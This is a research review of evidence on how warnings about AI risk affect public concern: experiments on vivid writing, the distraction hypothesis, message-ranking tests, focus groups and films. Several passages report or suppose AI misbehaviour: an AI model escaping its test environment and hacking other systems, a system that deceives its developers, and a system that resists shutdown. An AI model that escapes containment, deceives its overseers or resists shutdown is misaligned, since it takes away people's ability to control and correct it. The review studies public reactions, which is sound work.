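An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the true effect is about 0.25 points (2.8 standard errors). If the true effect were 0.14, the experiment would miss it about two times in three. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.32, so the result is compatible with no effect and with one about twice as large as the difference Clearer Thinking found.

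The average effect of stories on attitudes in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis would be about 0.35 points on this scale, which the Clearer Thinking experiment would probably have detected. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Shen and colleagues found for health stories, about 0.11 points. So the experiment is decent evidence against a large effect of detail, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

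It also tests length more than vividness. The long description of autonomous weapons mentioned drones in the war in Ukraine, which is both vivid and evidence. The one for superintelligence was mostly argument, explaining why a system told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Other descriptions included reassurance, such as that AI systems are not conscious as far as we know, or that human biases may be harder to fix than those of AI. Some descriptions may have alarmed people while others calmed them, and an average over all 16 problems could hide this.

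### Vividness and type of risk

Other experiments from 2026 come closer to separating how a text is written from what it contains. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of several articles about AI while keeping their content the same. In one version, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 people who read these articles answered questions before and after on 13 outcomes, including whether humans risk losing control of AI. The results favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

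Describing AI as if it had a mind may therefore do little to make people take misalignment seriously. But these articles were neutral explanations, and a humanlike description isn't necessarily vivid.

A further 97 people read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after reading, not with the other groups' answers. They also asked different questions about testing and control before and after, which may explain some of the change, or lack of change. The result on AI's effect on society is the most reliable, because that question was the same both times.

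Making a danger feel personal may have more effect than adding detail. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. They tested it in two experiments on problems unrelated to AI risk. The first, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding, and the personal stories described waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about cyberattacks on satellites. Some participants wrote a personal story with the system, some read a story by an expert, and some used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

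Writing a personal story made the problem feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen writer would feel closer to the problem than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time. Readers also got a concrete story, so detail alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The personal connection or the effort of writing may explain it.

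Feeling closer to the problem did not always change what people wanted done about it. The personal story raised support for action on satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because satellite security is a less polarised topic. They also used a more detailed measure of support in the satellite experiment, which may have picked up changes the science funding experiment missed. People who knew little about the topic tended to change more, as at Harvard. That could be another reason Clearer Thinking's descriptions had little effect, since about three-quarters of its participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

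No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied vividness and type of risk independently, by describing both misuse and misalignment in a plain and a vivid way. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used a similar design. It randomly assigned each participant one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary AI tool, and described either only how people used the tool or also what went wrong. The shorter version left participants to imagine the failure, so the two versions differed in information as well as style.

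The missing experiment would need four groups, one for each combination of risk (misuse or misalignment) and style (vivid or plain). Suppose vivid writing raises concern about misuse by 0.14 points more than concern about misalignment, and scores vary as much as in the Clearer Thinking study. Researchers would then need about 1,300 people per group, or 5,200 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also need several texts per group to avoid the problem in Roniger, where the results for fear and hope each depend on a single article.

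## Experiments on whether one AI risk crowds out another

Most experiments on AI warnings measure how a warning changes people's views of the danger it describes. Some critics are more concerned that talk of an AI catastrophe draws attention away from immediate harms, a claim known as the *distraction hypothesis*. In the most direct test so far, people who read about existential risk did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. The test did not compare misuse with misalignment, though, and a survey can't show what happens to budgets or news coverage.

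### The case for distraction

In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise its two main complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about the rules.

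Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender make a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination, and accuse AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender repeated the argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

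People can want more attention for immediate harms without thinking existential risk is imaginary. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that policymakers have limited resources and should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but still need to understand the existential threat.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps and find most of them unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, around the time that existential warnings became prominent, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential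 risk.

The crowding-out hypothesis can be about people or institutions. A reader might worry less about biased hiring software after seeing an article about AI causing human extinction. Or a newspaper might drop a story about hiring software to make room for that article, even if its readers are still just as worried about the software. Hanna and Bender's complaint is mostly about regulators, but experiments have mostly tested individuals.

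### The finite pool of worry

The psychological version of the hypothesis relies on the *finite pool of worry*, the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat should make them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber used this idea in 1997 to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

The early evidence was limited. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and van Lange, 2023) describes a 2004 experiment with only 14 farmers, who saw either a forecast of a very dry spring or climate figures from past seasons. Those who saw the forecast worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty.

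The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Their answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to them and their families, fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

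People did talk about climate change less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that people in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change on Facebook as the virus spread. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

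Some evidence supports a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, especially in 2020. However, different people may have been tweeting about climate change during the surges, so this doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

To test the idea, Ekinci and van Lange randomly assigned 402 people in the United Kingdom to read about either the threat of COVID-19 or the history of doors. Those who read about COVID-19 became more anxious, but they were no less willing to act on environmental problems. A second experiment, about helping refugees, had a similar result.

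One worry may also reduce another without the reverse being true. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023) analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. Growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, but growing concern about the environment often went with more concern about the economy. However, the surveys let people name at most two issues, so naming one left less room for others.

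A real fall in worry may also be reasonable. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* points out that people facing an urgent threat may deliberately give lower priority to chronic ones, such as air pollution. If a woman worries less about biased hiring software after reading about extinction, she may have no capacity left to worry about it, or she may have compared the two dangers and decided that the software deserves less worry.

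### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

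In the first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI would cause various problems or be capable of causing them, a measure they call *capability*. They then realised that this measure might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. In May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom separately about the *likelihood* of each outcome within ten years and its *impact* if it happened. In June, they asked another 4,800 Americans about all three measures.

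| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
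| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The effects, written as β in the paper, are in points on the scale. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four of those would look significant by luck at the usual cut-off of 0.05 even if none were true.

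The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but no less capable of causing immediate harms. Even people who had read them rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. Participants rated the impact of the two about the same, although extinction would kill far more people. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to capture that difference.

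One result favours the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment instead found a small, non-significant rise.

Chance alone does not explain the difference very well. The published p-values imply that each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.15 points, so a gap this wide would occur only about 1% of the time if the true effect were the same in both experiments. Half of the participants in the second experiment were in the United Kingdom, and each participant in that experiment rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in the third rated all the statements. Either difference could have affected the results. But anyone who looks through this many results will find a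 few surprising ones. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance.

If the fall was real, the headlines may have changed how people used the scale. After reading about human extinction, someone might rate the impact of biased hiring software 7 instead of 8 but be just as bothered by it. In the same experiment, the estimated likelihood of immediate harms rose by 0.36 points, although the rise was not significant after adjustment. For someone who would otherwise have rated immediate harms 7 on both scales, the two changes together would lower likelihood times impact from 49 to about 48.

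The third experiment was large and found no distraction effect. Given its margins of error, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point measures is unlikely. This is good evidence against a large effect, at least from a few headlines.

The headlines may still have shifted priorities a little. On the five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by about 0.1 points more than ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms. This shift did not crowd out concern about immediate harms.

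None of the three measures included a question about how worried people were, but Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people worry much more about present risks than future catastrophes.

### When worry spreads

Reading about one danger can also make unrelated dangers seem more common. Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, had people read a newspaper-style account of one person's death, supposedly for a study of news reporting. They then estimated the number of deaths from various causes in what looked like a separate questionnaire. The account contained almost no information about how common such deaths were, so readers had little reason to change their estimates.

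In experiments that Johnson and Tversky published in 1983, people who read a story about a death from leukaemia gave risk estimates about 40% higher than a control group did for all causes of death, from similar diseases to tornadoes. A sad story that never mentioned death or risk had almost the same effect. Readers even gave higher estimates for divorce and bankruptcy. A happy story lowered estimates across the board. The readers' mood seemed to matter more than the subject of the story.

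A general rise in worry has different consequences from displacement. Suppose a man rates his worry about immediate AI harms at 6 out of 10 and his worry about extinction at 4. If existential headlines displace his other worries, both ratings might end up at 5. If the headlines make him more worried in general, the ratings might rise to 7 and 5, and he would still worry more about immediate harms. His worry about immediate harms could also rise because he learned something about AI that applies to both dangers, such as how little its developers understand it. His worry about dangers unrelated to AI would help to distinguish these explanations.

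| Explanation | Concern about immediate AI harms | Concern about plane crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Worry is limited, so one danger displaces others | Falls | Falls |
| The headlines teach people something about AI | Rises | Stays the same |
| The headlines put people in a bad mood | Rises | Rises |

Hoes and Gilardi's results fit displacement worst, but they don't clearly support either of the other explanations. In the first experiment, people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose, but the evidence for a rise was weaker in the third. A control group that read gloomy headlines about other topics would have helped to separate the effect of mood from that of learning. Clearer Thinking's 16 AI concerns were positively correlated, which is also compatible with worry spreading from one risk to another, but some people may just be anxious about everything.

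The type of bad mood may matter too. In a 2003 study of Americans' reactions to the September 11 attacks, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues found that prompting people to feel fear raised their estimates of risk, while prompting anger lowered them. A story about a terrorist with an engineered virus might make readers angry as well as afraid, so it could raise their concern about other AI dangers less than a story about a system that nobody can shut down.

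### Closer rivals and fixed budgets

Hoes and Gilardi compared existential with immediate risks, so their results don't show whether warnings about misuse reduce concern about misalignment. They describe the existential narrative as one in which AI systems escape human control, and count deepfake pornography, a form of misuse, among the immediate risks. A warning about an AI-designed virus doesn't fit neatly into either category.

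Misuse and misalignment may compete more directly than extinction and biased software do, because the same safety teams and funders often work on both. Warnings about terrorists could also draw support away from work on misalignment, even if people could worry about any number of risks at once. Someone who has heard only about terrorists might conclude that AI is safe as long as the right people control it, and see no need to check whether the system itself has unintended goals.

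The experiments were also brief. Participants read five headlines and then answered questions, whereas the public has heard about AI risks for years. The pandemic gives better evidence of how prolonged exposure to one risk affects concern about another. After months of it, people in the United Kingdom still took climate change about as seriously as before. But they had known about climate change for decades, and their views of AI may be less settled.

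Individual concern can grow while an institution's resources stay fixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ekinci and van Lange cite a count in which COVID-19 accounted for at least a quarter of front-page online news articles in 11 countries between January and October 2020, which left less space for other problems. Foundations' budgets and parliaments' sitting days are also limited, at least in the short run.

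Even so, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, said after Hoes and Gilardi published their results that he had been wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and he thinks neither has happened. He also thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

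## Message ranking tests and focus groups

Campaigners who can use only one warning often choose it by asking people which of several they find most compelling. In these tests, Americans rank AI's effects on jobs and children above human extinction. Some campaigners conclude that they should bring up extinction later, if at all. Others reply that a ranking doesn't measure persuasion, and that a campaign about jobs won't produce the laws needed to prevent a catastrophe.

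### How choices become scores

In *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff, people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. After many rounds with different sets of messages, researchers can give each one a score. The simplest version is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose a woman compares four warnings, three at a time.

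| Warnings shown | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, children, engineered virus | Jobs | Virus |
| Jobs, children, AI takeover | Jobs | Takeover |
| Jobs, virus, takeover | Jobs | Takeover |
| Children, virus, takeover | Children | Takeover |

Each warning appears three times. The jobs warning gets the best pick every time, so it scores +1. The children warning scores +0.33, the virus warning −0.33 and the takeover warning −1.

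A respondent's scores show how she ranks the warnings but not how convincing she finds any of them, as with Quinnipiac's choice between two dangers. Averages over many people also show how consistently one message beats another, but these are still relative scores. Each round adds one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores add up to zero when all messages appear equally often. Unless they all tie, some messages will score below zero even if every one is excellent.

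### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues gave 1,063 Americans a MaxDiff test on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

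Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last overall. It was last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

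Of the six themes, weapons is the closest to misuse and existential risk the closest to misalignment. Misuse therefore did better than misalignment, as it did in the Quinnipiac poll, but neither theme did as well as the everyday harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as telling a story or appealing to consensus. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) similarly found, in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, that the choice of tactic typically has a small effect, with a median correlation of about 0.10. They also found that the tactic that works better on average can easily do worse in a particular case.

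But each theme's score depends on only three sentences. One mental health message was a very short story in which AI was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. It scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been zero. One weak sentence could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, and interviewing more people would not have fixed that. One failed story is also weak evidence against storytelling, since *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about individual victims raised concern more than statistical ones did.

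### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to warnings about AI.

The first reason comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. On this view, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets people's attention, but they then push the thought away.

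Terror management theory has done badly in replications. *Many Labs 4* (2019) tested 2,220 participants at 21 laboratories and could not reproduce the result of a classic 1994 experiment under any conditions. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) also failed to find the expected effects, and its pooled results did not differ significantly from zero. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reviewed the literature, which includes more than 800 studies. According to Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), their review may finally discredit the theory.

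Part of the theory has held up. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife et al., 2025), a study of 3,447 participants across 22 laboratories in 11 countries, confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, especially straight afterwards. But thinking about death does not necessarily lead people to reject the warning that prompted the thought.

The message test results also fit this explanation poorly. Weapons of mass destruction kill people, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. The children theme also brought up death. Focus group participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots.

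People's difficulty in understanding exponential growth is better established, and it could explain why they find a rapid AI takeover hard to believe. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could speed up in a way that people don't expect from everyday experience. Still, a reader can understand a one-sentence warning that AI could kill everyone without understanding exponential growth.

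The lack of a personal connection fits the results best, and it also fits the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which writing a story about their own lives made people feel closer to a policy problem. However, the connection can't be purely personal. People aged 65 and over, many of them retired, were among those who responded most strongly to the messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of their families or of society.

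A simpler explanation is that many people doubt AI will cause extinction. Only 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought it likely. People who think a claim is false have good reason to call it the least compelling, however they feel about death.

### Preferring a message and acting on it

A ranking test asks people to judge their own reactions, which they can get wrong. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial with the climate group Extinction Rebellion that showed advertisements to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions and pictures of local flooding worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*.

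The AI Impacts survey is another reason for caution, since its participants rated a text about music as the third most compelling argument that AI threatens humanity.

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. Defenders of message testing can cite this result, but it could arise because people who already support a cause tend to like its messages. It therefore doesn't show whether the message people prefer also changes more minds, which is what a campaigner choosing between two messages needs to know.

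A randomised trial provides better evidence that extinction is a poor motivator. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports these scores from the trial's index.

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
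| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The trial measured behaviour as well as opinions, and more than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had said it would show different harms to different groups, which avoids asking the same person to choose between messages.

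Extinction came last in two countries with two different methods. Its score of 14 is lower than those of the other harms, but doesn't show whether people who read about extinction were more willing to act than people who read nothing.

The two studies agree less about which message should come first. Jobs led the American test, which had no environmental theme, but scored only 58 in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups suggest why the jobs message might disappoint campaigners. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who fear that AI will replace them may therefore choose the jobs message every time, but respond by retraining rather than writing to their representative.

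Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. If anger causes people to act, warnings that blame someone should prompt more action than warnings that don't. Stories about terrorists would benefit, but a campaigner could also blame a reckless company for building a system it can't control.

### Everyday harms or extinction first

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with jobs, children and relationships, then connect these concerns to broader rules. For example, public outcry over a teenager's suicide might lead to a law that makes companies test their systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda.

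*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner linked partly to harmful online content. Her father's campaign began with what Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers much more, and the government has since extended it to chatbots. A narrow harm can therefore lead to a broad law, though this one is still about what people see online. The essay describes the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI as its "least proven claim".

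Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots or other symbolic measures. An age limit might satisfy worried parents without addressing a system that deceives its developers inside a company's own network. A campaign on jobs has the same problem, because a government can respond by funding retraining.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long taken the opposite approach. MIRI (2024) reports that several people advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and less bold, but that it decided to ignore them and state its views plainly. Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* gives four reasons for doing so.

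Soares's first reason is honesty. He thinks people notice when a speaker presents a lesser worry in place of the real one, and then stop trusting the speaker. Second, he argues that measures against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorists would not stop companies from building superintelligence, which he wants governments to prevent. His third reason is that there may be too little time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues' test has little bearing on any of these reasons, since an unpopular message can still be the only one that promotes the right policy.

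The fourth reason, that direct warnings are well received, is easier to check. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which a guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material, and an elected official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and five praised it strongly. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. The praise came from people who agreed to endorse the book, so it is weak evidence of how others would respond.

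It is hard to learn from single cases. For example, Soares and a friend disagreed about why SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, failed. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought it might have passed if it had been slightly milder. Soares thought it was already too mild. He argued that politicians took it for ordinary regulation because nobody who expected extinction would ask companies for little more than annual safety reports. He concedes that the bill's failure fits both views.

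ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argues that most people have never heard the case for extinction risk, rather than having heard and rejected it. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". If he is right, we would expect a one-sentence message to score low because it can't explain much. However, the AI Impacts survey gave people fuller arguments, and their estimates barely changed.

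ControlAI has mostly tested its approach on politicians. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the person who came up with its plan for lobbying lawmakers, reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. A critic who replied to the post counted only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among those supporters. He looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Some advisers had told ControlAI that it would be impossible to get politicians to put their names to a warning about extinction. The signatures prove those advisers wrong, but they don't establish whether the politicians would give up anything else to act on the warning.

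The two sides often have different audiences in mind, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build a mass movement, while ControlAI needs to persuade a few hundred legislators. The essay that argues against opening with extinction also describes ControlAI's work with parliamentarians as crucial.

### A real incident in place of expert warnings

Some campaigners want to start with everyday harms and work up to catastrophe in a single message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes an attempt to do this in American focus groups. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show which lines they like or dislike. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and then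 on 13 and 20 August.

The script that emerged has four steps:

1. AI is already causing problems, such as lost jobs, harm to children and unwanted data centres.
2. More worrying problems are emerging, such as an AI model that escaped its test environment.
3. In future, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI could threaten humanity by itself.
4. Companies are not taking safety seriously enough, so the government should step in.

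In July, Engagious tried to make the third step of the script believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, more details had come out about the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future risks that had seemed like conjecture to the July groups seemed plausible to the August groups, and Engagious reports that the four-step story worked with both liberal and conservative men and women.

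This is what we would expect if people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. It also supports the idea that extinction messages were less persuasive because people didn't believe them, rather than because they feared death. The incident involved a system acting outside its developers' control, so a real case may do more than a villain to make warnings about misalignment persuasive.

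However, focus groups are small, and Engagious had no control group that heard the old script in August. It calls the effect "sizable", but its summary gives no scores. Differences between the people in the two rounds could have contributed to the result, as could other changes to the script. For example, Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive and probably prompted some of the participants' references to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

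Engagious also did not test the order of the steps, because no group heard about catastrophe first. It can conclude that a message that starts with jobs and ends with extinction can work, but not that it works better than one that starts with extinction.

People may not have needed persuading about catastrophe to support regulation. In July, participants backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were more open to these specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

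### Quotations without names

Engagious named the executives, so conservatives may have rejected the messengers rather than the message. Michael Toscano and Lyman Stone of the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws, avoided this problem by leaving quotations unattributed. Their survey of almost 6,200 Americans, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quoted five public figures.

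| Source of the quotation | What it said | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | The builders of AI must develop moral judgement as part of their work | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The United States must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
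| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Voters preferred quotations calling for care, and even one attacking AI, to praise for it. But some quotations were easier to agree with than others. Few people would object to moral judgement, whereas Hawley's statement contains several contestable claims about who gains from AI. Agreement with a quotation also doesn't mean that it changed anyone's mind, and none of the five mentioned extinction.

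Another survey question compares misuse with loss of control more directly. Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. They found that 70% wanted a company penalised if its AI system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if the system went rogue and shut down a power plant. The terrorism scenario did no better here, perhaps because voters were asked to suppose the harm had happened, so they didn't have to find it likely. They may also have been judging the company's responsibility rather than the size of the danger, since the same share, 70%, wanted penalties if a chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide.

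## Public reactions to films, books and real AI incidents

Most warnings about catastrophe reach people through films, books and the news, where researchers don't control who sees what. The best-studied cases are two films, one about nuclear war and one about climate change. Both made people think about the danger and some worry more, but there is little sign that either changed national opinion on policy. Works and incidents that make AI misalignment concrete are newer, and there is much less evidence about how people react to them.

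### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Both sides of the nuclear debate expected it to change minds. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, and supporters of deterrence predicted public hysteria.

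The broadcast of *The Day After* was also a test of Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that a film about nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the many studies of it and found essentially no effect on how likely people thought a war was. But Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, report that these estimates changed among households they questioned two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In a poll that Overpeck cites, people thought nuclear war was less likely after watching.

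The clearest effect was that people thought about nuclear war more often after the broadcast, although this faded within several weeks. They also expected a bleaker aftermath, and fewer thought there would be adequate shelter, medical care or food.

Viewers' opinions on policy hardly changed. Fiske lists 14 studies that found no effect on these opinions. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports national telephone surveys conducted on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. The one surprising change they found was a boost for President Ronald Reagan, because the film's opponents had expected it to undermine his nuclear policies.

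Support for a mutual freeze had little room to grow, since 77% of Americans already favoured one. The film also showed what a nuclear war would do without showing how to prevent one, so viewers could fit it to the policy they already preferred. Overpeck describes two politically active families who discussed it on television. Both thought it argued against deterrence, but one family called it propaganda and the other a slap in the face for the complacent.

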